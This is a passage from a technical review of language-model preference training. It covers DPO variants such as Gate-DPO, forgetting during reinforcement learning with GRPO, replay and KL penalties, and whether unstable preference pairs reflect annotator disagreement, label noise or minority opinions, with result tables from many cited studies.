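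Gradient-Gated DPO, or Gate-DPO, instead weakens the push on a rejected response once it has become unlikely. For each rejected response, Mouiche and Bahi compute s, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives its tokens, and turn it into a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Gate-DPO margin = β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − gate × log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

When s is 0.20, the gate is 0.99 and training is almost ordinary DPO. When s is 0.05, the gate is 0.08 and the push on the rejected response nearly disappears. The gate also slows the margin's growth, so the pair keeps more of its weight and training continues to raise the chosen response.

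The table shows average changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, in nats. IPO and Cal-DPO are earlier variants of DPO that aim for a fixed target instead of an ever larger margin.

| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
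| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gate-DPO raised the probability of chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, but Cal-DPO did almost as well on this measure in the test above. Ordinary DPO also doesn't always cause a large drop. On LLaMA-7B, it lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by only 0.06 nats on HH-RLHF and raised it by 1.13 nats on UltraFeedback. When Mouiche and Bahi tried Ren and Sutherland's extra fine-tuning, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 12.20 nats, slightly more than without it.

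The evidence that Gate-DPO produces better answers is weaker. Two GPT models compared answers from gated and ungated training, and the gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time across 32 comparisons. But these comparisons all used the same 30 prompts, too few to distinguish 52% from a tie. Mouiche and Bahi did not use human judges or standard benchmarks. They also didn't count forgetting events, which gating could make more or less frequent. Learned pairs would keep more of their weight, which should help them recover from other updates, but they would also disturb other pairs for longer.

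Other methods also keep the probability of chosen responses from falling. *ACPO* (2026) scales down the rejected response's part of the loss. In its tests on models that handle both images and text, the reward of chosen responses levelled off, while under ordinary DPO it declined after about 1,000 steps. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), a more theoretical paper, changes the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

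Keeping the reward of chosen responses from falling doesn't necessarily preserve the model's other abilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports on a version of DPO that includes continued supervised fine-tuning. The reward of chosen responses stayed almost flat, between −0.072 and +0.052, while the reward of rejected responses fell to −14.2. The model still got worse at some tasks, and the experiments did not identify the cause.

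The remedies also do not clearly beat ordinary DPO on tasks with checkable answers. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 versions of DPO on school mathematics, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and five random seeds. DPOP, which penalizes any fall in the chosen response's probability below its starting value, scored 53.6%, compared with 52.2% for Cal-DPO and 49.8% for ordinary DPO. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only five seeds per method, the test could easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

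## Does reinforcement learning make models lose what they had learned?

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, provides the clearest recent evidence that language models repeatedly learn and forget the same examples. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. These rewards don't depend on anyone's preferences, so a model that becomes less likely to solve a problem has clearly got worse at it.

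### Answers that come and go

*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* calls it temporal forgetting when a model gets a question right at some checkpoint but wrong at the last. The researchers trained each of three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on 4,000 mathematics problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model. They saved eight checkpoints during training and tested them with greedy decoding. The temporal forgetting score is the percentage of questions forgotten in this way, and the table gives its range across the three models.

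| Test | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.4–17.4 | 14.2–29.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 16.3–19.0 | 15.0–19.0 |
| AMC | 10.0–30.0 | 20.0–25.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7–23.3 | 6.7–20.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.9–45.5 | 49.0–56.1 |

The paper's abstract describes the range from 6.4% to 56.1% as a share of final errors, but by the paper's definition it is a share of all questions. As shares of final errors, the two results would be about 32% and 75%.

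The highest forgetting scores all come from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The final models answered between 13.1% and 33.8% of its questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Pure guessing would produce a forgetting score of about 65%, so these results are weak evidence of forgetting. Forgetting scores still reached 30% on the four mathematics tests, where guessing matters much less, but AMC and AIME are small tests, and a single AIME question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

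The researchers also counted forgetting events, in which a model goes from right to wrong on a question. During reinforcement learning, the general 7-billion-parameter model had at least one forgetting event on 32.3% of OlympiadBench questions and 52.5% of AMC questions. Its temporal forgetting scores on these tests were 19.0% and 30.0%, so it forgot roughly another 13% and 23% of the questions at some point but answered them correctly at the end.

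Greedy decoding can exaggerate such changes, so better evidence comes from temporal sampling, which spreads a fixed number of attempts across several checkpoints. Taking 64 attempts from eight checkpoints instead of only the last one raised pass@64, the probability that at least one of the 64 is right, by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC and 4 on AIME 2025. Some of this gain may come from greater variety among the answers, but earlier checkpoints could apparently solve problems that the final model almost never solved. Temporal sampling doesn't repair the final model, though, and it requires storing and running all eight checkpoints.

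Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, found similar turnover on problems that combine text and images. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of previously solved problems that it got wrong kept rising. Late in training, it got about 190 of the roughly 500 problems it had ever solved wrong.

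Their evidence from training problems is less convincing. They rechecked problems for which every sampled answer had been correct, and 21% of the 1,275 rechecks contained at least one wrong answer. With eight answers per check, a model with a constant success rate of 97% would give at least one wrong answer in about 22% of rechecks, so this result could occur without any forgetting.

### How a fixed dataset gives a changing signal

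Shen and colleagues study what they call endogenous forgetting, in which a model loses abilities because of changes that training itself causes, even though the set of prompts stays the same. Their explanation starts with how the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), decides what to reinforce. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

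advantage = reward of the answer − average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient, so the model learns nothing from it.

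For a problem with success rate p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

The prompts that change the model are therefore mostly those it gets right only some of the time. As the model improves, easier problems stop changing it and harder ones begin to. The answers it learns from also change, because it writes new ones at every step.

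In DPO, a preference pair keeps gaining weight as its margin falls. In GRPO, a problem starts contributing to training again when its success rate slips from 100% to 90%, but it contributes almost nothing if the rate falls to nearly zero. The model can then recover its ability to solve that problem only if training on other problems happens to help.

Training on other problems can also do harm. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive a formula much like the one Ren and Sutherland use for DPO. After a small update on one answer, the log-probability of an answer to another problem changes by approximately

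change in log-probability ≈ learning rate × advantage × similarity

where similarity is the dot product of the two answers' gradients. When Nguyen and colleagues tracked correct answers that the original models had written, these answers became less likely as training went on.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. On AIME 2025, it raised the average success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 7.0% to 14.1%, but lowered its chance of solving a problem at least once in 102 attempts from 67.6% to 58.6%. Across three models and four tests, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 102 to 256 attempts fell in ten of twelve cases.

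Reinforcement learning can make a model lose what it had learned partly because it can only reinforce answers the model writes. If the model has two correct ways to solve a problem, training mostly strengthens the one it already uses more. On the Minerva test, Qwen models initially solved some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, so the models gradually stopped using code, even though code had been more accurate on Minerva.

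### The same answers in a different order

To test whether the changing signal causes forgetting, Shen and colleagues collected the correct answers with positive advantages from reinforcement-learning runs. They then trained two fresh copies of the original model with one pass of supervised fine-tuning over these answers, one copy in the order the answers had appeared and the other in random order. They tested six combinations of model and task, and the table shows three. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

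| Task and model | Order | pass@1 | pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 3B | Original | 23.2 | 51.9 | 15.6 | 7.9 |
| | Shuffled | 26.0 | 59.4 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 53.2 | 71.2 | 41.8 | 12.4 |
| | Shuffled | 57.0 | 77.6 | 37.5 | 4.3 |
| Knights and Knaves, Qwen 2.5 3B | Original | 51.0 | 79.6 | 54.0 | 9.5 |
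| | Shuffled | 47.9 | 79.2 | 48.6 | 7.2 |

The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six cases. It also made success rates on individual problems rise and fall more in total.

Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, is the exception on final results. The model forgot more in the original order there too, but it also learned more and finished with a better result than with shuffling. The original order gave higher attained gains in every case, perhaps because easier answers prepared the model for harder ones. Less forgetting therefore doesn't always produce a better final model, although shuffling gave a higher pass@1 in four of the six cases.

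The results were similar when the researchers also included answers from groups in which every answer was right. So the forgetting isn't caused only by mastered problems dropping out of training. Changes in the style and content of the answers probably matter too.

This is good evidence that the order of the data can cause forgetting without reinforcement learning. It doesn't show how much of the forgetting in reinforcement learning comes from the order of the data, because supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of correct answers, while reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong ones.

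### Replaying old successes

Shuffling isn't possible during real reinforcement learning, since the model hasn't written the later answers yet. Shen and colleagues instead store correct answers as the model produces them and train on some of them again at each step:

total objective = usual objective + λ × average log-probability per token of the replayed answers

The method uses λ = 0.1. It favours problems with a low recent success rate and temporarily avoids those it has just replayed, so that it doesn't keep repeating the same few.

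Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight cases. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on mathematics, it cut the loss from 17.5 to 4.5 percentage points and raised final pass@1 from 34.4% to 41.3%. The attained gain was smaller with replay (22.1 points against 28.2), but the model finished with a higher score because it kept more of that gain.

The exception was a puzzle in which letters stand for digits in a sum. Ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no unrecovered loss here (0.2 points, against 1.7 with replay), but only because it largely stopped learning within 150 steps. Its pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so the model solved almost every puzzle either always or never. Almost no groups still contained both right and wrong answers, so the training signal had nearly disappeared. With replay, pass@1 reached 58.6%.

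This case also shows that unrecovered loss can understate the harm done by forgetting. If the success rate on a puzzle falls from 1% to zero, the loss is only one percentage point, but the model no longer has any correct answers to learn from.

Replay didn't help everywhere, and it slightly lowered a Llama model's pass@1 on programming, from 60.5% to 59.6%. It also adds training on correct answers at every step, so some of the higher accuracy may come from that training rather than from reduced forgetting. All these results come from held-out problems. On the training problems, the researchers found substantial forgetting in mathematics but little in programming.

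Qin and colleagues use a method that uses fewer resources and stores only the prompts. The model writes new answers to problems it has already mastered. If some of these answers are wrong, the group again contains both right and wrong answers, and training can correct the errors. In a controlled comparison, the researchers delayed the review of some prompts by 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the model's performance on those prompts fell behind its performance on the same prompts when reviewed immediately.

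With about 2% of training prompts set aside for review, average accuracy across eight tests rose from 60.3% to 64.1%, and the number of once-solved problems the model now got wrong fell from about 190 to 155. Reviewing randomly chosen old prompts instead raised accuracy to 62.9%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on tracking which problems the model had mastered.

Baroian and Berger's *Prompt replay* (2026) had less success reusing prompts that the model got right about half the time. Accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training at first but ended at the same level, which they blame on reusing prompts too aggressively. Returning to a prompt also can't help much once the model's success rate on it is near zero, whereas a stored answer still shows the model what to do.

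### Why a KL penalty protects less

The penalty for drifting from the reference model usually takes the form of a reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

penalty = β × Σ π(answer) × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

The sum covers all possible answers and weights each term by the current model's probability, π, so an answer that the model has stopped giving has almost no weight. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer a probability of 5%, and training removes that answer completely and raises the probabilities of all other answers in proportion. The sum is then −log 0.95, or about 0.05. With a β of 0.01, the larger of the two values that Shen and colleagues tested, the penalty is about 0.0005, which is tiny compared with a reward of 1.

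The penalty also can't protect what the model learns during training, because the reference model never had those abilities. And it discourages all changes, including useful ones. On mathematics, both values of β reduced the attained gain and left more unrecovered loss than replay. On programming, where the original model could already solve most problems in 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved this ability, but the model learned much less.

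Reversing the direction of the KL divergence weights each term by the reference model's probabilities instead. The penalty then grows without limit as the probability of a previously likely answer approaches zero. Nguyen and colleagues combined this penalty with training only on problems where the model's greedy answer was wrong. On AIME 2025, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 72.0% of problems within 102 attempts, compared with 58.6% after ordinary GRPO. Because the experiment changed both the penalty and the choice of training problems, it doesn't show how much each contributed. Replay has a similar effect, but it protects stored correct answers, including those the model learned during training.

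Despite these losses, reinforcement learning may preserve a model's other skills better than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models on one task with checkable answers and tested them on others. Supervised fine-tuning caused larger drops on the other tasks, even when it improved the target task no more than reinforcement learning did. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference. The researchers attribute the advantage to training on the model's own recent answers, which changes the model less than imitating answers from elsewhere.

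A model that learns from its own answers can forget problems and still appear to preserve its other skills, because the results on those skills are average accuracies, which don't show how many individual problems were lost.

### What carries over to learned preference rewards

There seems to be no comparable experiment that follows individual prompts across many checkpoints while a model trains against a learned reward model. The closest is *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, and compared its answers before and after training. On UltraFeedback, the reward model gave the new answer a lower score for 37.7% of prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo judged 26.5% of the new answers to be worse.

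These figures don't measure forgetting on their own, because two answers sampled from the same unchanged model would usually get different scores, and the second would be lower about half the time. Zhu and colleagues also tried extra training on the original answer whenever it scored higher, which is similar to replay, and the two figures fell to 33.6% and 24.1%.

Other work with learned rewards reports averages, which sometimes hide losses. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), the average reward score rose steadily during PPO, but the final model was worse than the original at some types of task. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that training against a reward model on one set of conversational prompts noticeably harmed coding. In one *Ultra-DPO* (2026) experiment, by contrast, the reward score and the win rate of the model's answers rose together throughout training. None of these results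 shows whether performance on individual prompts oscillated.

Some of the causes should carry over. The model still uses the same parameters for every prompt and still learns from answers it writes itself, so training on one prompt can disturb another, and good answers that become rare get few chances to recover. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which prompts share no parameters. The direct effect of an answer's own reward on its probability is proportional to

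probability² × (score of the answer − current average score for that prompt)

If an answer's probability falls from 50% to 5%, this effect becomes 100 times weaker.

The all-or-nothing training signal carries over less well to training with a reward model. Reward models score answers on a continuous scale, so the answers in a group rarely all get the same score, and a prompt rarely stops contributing altogether. The original version of GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even tiny differences in score can produce full-sized updates. If these differences are mostly errors in the reward model, continued training on a prompt could itself cause oscillation.

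A continuous score also makes it harder to say what counts as forgetting. An answer with a score of 2 is above average when the model's answers to that prompt average 1, but below average once they average 3. Training then makes that answer less likely, although it is as good as before. Whether the model has lost anything depends on whether people would also judge the newer, higher-scoring answers to be better.

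For the same reason, replay would be riskier with a reward model. A correct solution to a mathematics problem stays correct and is safe to store, but a reward model may mistakenly give a bad answer a high score, and replay would then keep training the model on that answer.

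## Are unstable pairs the ones people disagree about?

There is a good theoretical reason to think unstable pairs might be the ones people disagree about, but no direct evidence. The theory works best when a dataset records many people's votes on each pair, but most preference datasets record only one vote per pair.

### The argument from divided votes

Suppose many annotators judge the same two responses, and a share p of them prefers A to B. Let m be the reward margin of A over B. If training uses all the votes, the average loss on this pair is

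average loss = −p × log σ(m) − (1 − p) × log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest when the model's implied probability, σ(m), equals the share of people who prefer A. Solving for the margin gives

best margin = log(p / (1 − p))

This is 2.20 if 90% of people prefer A, and 0.20 if 55% do.

In practice a margin never settles at its best value, because updates on other pairs keep moving it. Suppose the margin at each checkpoint differs from its best value by a random amount, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model gets the pair wrong whenever the margin falls below zero.

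| Share preferring A | Best margin | Chance of being wrong at a checkpoint | Average forgetting events over eight checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 34% | 1.6 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 21% | 1.2 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.4% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.0006% | 0.00004 |

If real margins behave like this, forgetting events should occur mostly on pairs that divide people almost evenly. They would be a poor measure of milder disagreement, because a pair on which a quarter of people disagree with the majority would be nearly as stable as one on which a tenth do.

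The figure of 0.5 is invented, but there is some reason to use it for every pair. The loss pulls a margin back towards its best value with a strength proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the 55% pair and 0.09 for the 90% pair. If the model trains on one vote at a time, the votes also push the margin around, with a variance proportional to p(1 − p). For small steps the two effects cancel, and the fluctuations are equally large for both pairs. Disturbances from other pairs don't cancel in this way, so the divided pair, which is pulled back more strongly, may be somewhat steadier than the table implies.

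Reward models respond to divided votes roughly as the formula predicts. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained some reward models on the share of annotators who chose each response and others on only the majority verdict. The models trained on shares gave smaller margins. This supports the first half of the argument, that disagreement shrinks margins, but they didn't measure whether the smaller margins changed sign during training.

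### One label per pair

When a pair has only one recorded label, p is 1 and the formula has no finite solution. The pair's own label therefore doesn't keep the margin near zero, however much people would disagree about the pair. Any conflict has to come from similar pairs with the opposite label.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 requests for encouragement, each with a warm reply and a blunt one, and a different annotator judges each pair. Of the annotators, 55 choose the warm reply and 45 the blunt one. If the model can't distinguish the requests, it effectively has a single margin for warmth over bluntness, and the best value of that margin is again 0.20. Measured against their own labels, the 55 warm-labelled pairs then have a margin of 0.20 and the 45 blunt-labelled pairs have a margin of −0.20. With the fluctuations assumed above, the model gets the warm-labelled pairs wrong 34% of the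 time and the blunt-labelled pairs wrong 66% of the time.

All 100 pairs would then be unstable, and whenever the model forgot the 55, it would learn the 45 at the same checkpoint. Such opposite changes would be better evidence of a conflict than a high forgetting count on any one pair.

When the split is more lopsided, the dissenting pairs have no forgetting events because the model never learns them. If 90 annotators choose the warm reply and 10 the blunt one, the 10 dissenting pairs have a margin of −2.20, and the model misranks them at practically every checkpoint.

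A model that can tell the requests apart may instead memorize each label. Every margin can then grow, and the pairs look stable even though people would disagree about all of them. The amount of instability on a contested topic therefore depends partly on what the model memorizes.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization directly in two preference datasets, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. For each dataset, they trained a reward model with about a billion parameters separately on 25 random subsets, so that each pair was in 20 of them. They defined a pair's memorization as the average probability the model gave the recorded choice when it had trained on the pair, minus the average when it hadn't.

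Memorization was strongest on pairs where users much preferred one response, while close calls gained less from being in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this the opposite of what should happen, since an ideal model would memorize controversial comparisons and work out the obvious ones without memorizing them. The result is mildly encouraging for the argument about instability, because it suggests that models don't simply memorize every close call and push its margin far from zero. But in the smaller dataset, the training objective used the strength of each user's preference, which probably exaggerates the effect. Also, a person who only slightly prefers one response may still prefer the same one as everyone else.

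### What people disagree about

Two datasets include each annotator's individual judgements, so researchers can study disagreement directly. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses, leaving out pairs on which every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

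The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories. The figures are percentages of diverging pairs and add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | What "pretend you are a PostgreSQL server" asks for | 20 | 22 |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38 | 44 |
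| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of hot pots | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14 | 22 |
| Complexity | How technical an account of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16 | 0 |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or say it's impossible | 4 | 4 |
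| Complying or refusing | Helping to design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5 | 4 |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to turn down a question with a prejudiced premise | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in a response | A false claim about an algorithm | 14 | 24 |

The most common cause of these disagreements in both datasets is how long an answer should be, and most of the disagreements are not about values in the usual sense. Those about safety and refusals come closest, and they are fairly common in MultiPref but rare in HelpSteer2. So even if unstable pairs were exactly the pairs people disagree about, most of them might be disputes about length and layout.

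Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The "errors" row doesn't contradict this, since it covers faults in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. But the list has no category for an annotator who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. The researchers looked for reasons why sensible people might differ and nearly always found one, but that reason may not have caused the disagreement.

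Some of the disagreement probably comes from people being inconsistent. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. This is the rate we would expect if each choice had a 20% chance of departing from what the person usually prefers, since two sessions would then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. With the same 20% chance, two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time, and an outsider could easily mistake their inconsistency for a difference of opinion.

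Slight preferences were the least consistent, and the researchers used only the strong ones in their later tests. The best evidence of real disagreement in the data from Zhang and colleagues is therefore the smaller set of pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. These pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

Removing a few careless annotators wouldn't solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's judgements varied within a theme and compared this with a random baseline for that person. Most people were more consistent than their baseline, but the scores ran continuously from low to high, with no separate group of bad annotators.

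### Why a small margin is a poor sign of disagreement

If disagreement shrinks margins, a reward model's scores should reveal which pairs are contested. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, and it didn't work. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict average ratings gave its favoured response the following average leads:

| Annotators' judgements | Average lead |
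|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 1.57 |
| Diverged | 1.22 |
| Strongly preferred opposite responses | 1.34 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |

The model's scores for the two responses differed almost as much when people disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. The scores differed least when people thought the responses were equally good. A small difference therefore suggested indifference more than disagreement, a limitation of using a single score that we also saw with the Bradley-Terry model.

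The researchers also used small score differences to pick out pairs with strongly diverging preferences. They measured success by the chance that a random diverging pair ranks as more divided than a random pair people agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5. Models that give each response a single score scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority verdict didn't help. On MultiPref it lowered the average probability a Bradley-Terry model gave its favoured response, even on pairs where annotators agreed, for which the average fell from 0.79 to 0.67. This may explain why Fang and colleagues found smaller margins with vote shares while Zhang and colleagues found no useful signal, since margins can shrink overall without shrinking most on the pairs people disagree about.

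These results are evidence against using a finished model's margins to identify the pairs people disagree about. A margin's history during training may still contain more information than its final value. But the argument that unstable pairs are the contested ones assumes that contested pairs have margins close to zero, and on held-out data most of them don't.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with distributional reward models, which predict a spread of possible scores for each response. In one version, each response's score has a mean and a standard deviation, and the difference between two scores follows a normal distribution. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training makes the predicted shares of these labels match the annotators' votes.

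Suppose response A leads B by 1 on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of people prefer A, 16% call it a tie and almost nobody prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 60% for A, 17% for a tie and 23% for B, so the pair is contested despite having the same average lead.

This version scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at picking out diverging pairs. Another version, which predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That is well above chance, but it means this version still ranks the wrong pair as more divided about a third of the time. Both versions were about as good as ordinary reward models at predicting which response people prefer, with accuracies of 66–68%.

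The predicted spread also has to be interpreted with care. Fang and colleagues point out that if a model learns only from which response won, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves its predictions unchanged. The size of the spread then has no fixed meaning. Zhang and colleagues should have less of this problem, because their cut-offs for slight and strong preferences fix the scale.

### Can a noise detector tell error from dissent?

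Other researchers treat much of this disagreement as bad data. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding wrong labels, on five popular datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged as suspect |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
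| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The 39% figure for HH-RLHF probably doesn't mean that 39% of its labels were mistakes. If it did, error would be a far more likely explanation for unstable pairs than differences in values. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from single responses with their own labels, and their count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is about twice its number of pairs. The tool apparently judged each label without comparing the response with its alternative, so a good reply that lost to a better one would look mislabelled. The tool flagged nearly half of SHP, most likely because nobody could predict those labels from the responses alone.

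Nor do low figures show that people agree. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, while preferences diverged on 24% of pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2.

More fundamentally, tools of this kind flag labels that conflict with what a model has learned from other examples, so they flag sincere minority views as well as mistakes. In the example with 90 warm labels and 10 blunt ones, a detector would flag the 10 blunt ones whether those annotators had clicked the wrong button or meant what they said. Pan and colleagues list "subjective bias" as a cause of noise, alongside fatigue and inattention. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) instead calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

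The data maps described earlier have the same limitation. Swayamdipta and colleagues also ran their confidence-based detector on the original data and checked samples by hand. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. The detector found problematic examples, but it didn't separate the mislabelled ones from the ambiguous ones.

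The difference is easy to state mathematically. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define a mislabelled dataset as one in which every label has the same chance, ε, of being flipped. In an uncertain dataset, the chance of each label depends on how far apart the responses are:

P(label favours A) = σ((true reward of A − true reward of B) / ω)

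A larger ω makes the labels more random. With ω equal to 1, a response that is better by 0.2 loses 45% of the time, and one that is better by 2.2 loses 10% of the time. Uncertainty therefore mostly affects pairs whose responses are close in quality, while mislabelling affects all pairs equally.

Im and Li prove that, in a simplified model, the two kinds of noise have almost the same effect on accuracy when their overall rates are equal. It is therefore hard to tell from a trained model's accuracy which kind of noise its data contained. Both definitions also assume a single true reward, so neither can represent two groups of people who want different things.

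Asking annotators to review their own labels works better. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the labels that annotators had given and later rejected, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mistakes had caused some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and nobody seems to have repeated the exercise on preference pairs.

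### Minority preferences stay wrong

The clearest evidence on contested values in DPO comes from *No Preference Left Behind*, by Yao and colleagues. They used GPT-3.5 to turn survey questions and their possible answers into short dialogues. The questions were about global issues, such as whether the availability of foreign products is good for the country. In each preference pair, the chosen response expressed an opinion that followed the survey results for the United States, Pakistan or South Africa, and the rejected response expressed a different opinion picked at random.

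In both GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, reward margins rose for the most common opinion but stayed negative and kept falling for the least common one.

The margin formula predicts this. Suppose a question has six possible opinions, one held by 50% of people and another by 5%, and the rejected opinion is equally likely to be any of the other five. The majority opinion is then chosen over the minority one in 10% of all pairs (0.50 × 1/5), and the minority over the majority in 1% (0.05 × 1/5). The minority opinion is chosen in one of every 11 pairs that compare the two, so its best margin is log(1/10), or −2.30. A model that reached this margin would get nearly all the pairs where the minority opinion was chosen over the majority one wrong at nearly every checkpoint.

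Few preference pairs come closer to contested values than these, and on average they stayed misranked. The published curves are averages, so the rankings of some individual pairs may have flipped during training. The data is also synthetic, and opinions rarely conflict so directly in real conversations.

The paper's alternative to DPO, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, separates the opinions before comparing responses. The model first learns to predict how common each opinion is, then learns which response fits a given opinion. "Foreign products help us" and "foreign products harm us" are no longer ranked against each other, because each is the right answer to a different prompt. This also suggests a way to recognize pairs that reflect a conflict of values, since they should become easy to learn when the prompt states the opinion.

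### How to tell the causes apart

A pair could be unstable or persistently wrong for at least four reasons. Researchers can't tell these apart using a forgetting count, but each leads to a prediction they could check.

| Cause | Likely behaviour in training | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's error | Steadily wrong if similar pairs have correct labels | The same annotator reverses the choice when asked again |
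| Ambiguous prompt | Margin near zero, with frequent changes | People split on the pair, but agree once the prompt states what the user wants |
| Minority values | Steadily wrong, or unstable if the split is nearly even | The same people repeat their choices, and knowing who they are helps predict them |
| Limited model capacity | Learned late or repeatedly lost | People agree, and a larger model learns the pair and keeps it |

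The "likely behaviour" column is partly guesswork, and the causes overlap. For example, both the model and the annotator can get a difficult mathematics problem wrong. A pair can also be unstable by chance, because of the order of the training data, in which case it should be stable in runs with different random seeds.

Existing experiments cover parts of this table. Gao and colleagues found that flipping the labels of hard pairs didn't help, which is evidence against error as the main cause of difficulty but doesn't distinguish between the other three. How people read may offer clues about ambiguity. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how annotators moved through the prompt and the two responses. Re-reading was associated with agreement, and longer paths that looped back and forth with disagreement. These patterns could help to identify uncertain annotators,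 but they haven't been shown to distinguish uncertainty from conviction.

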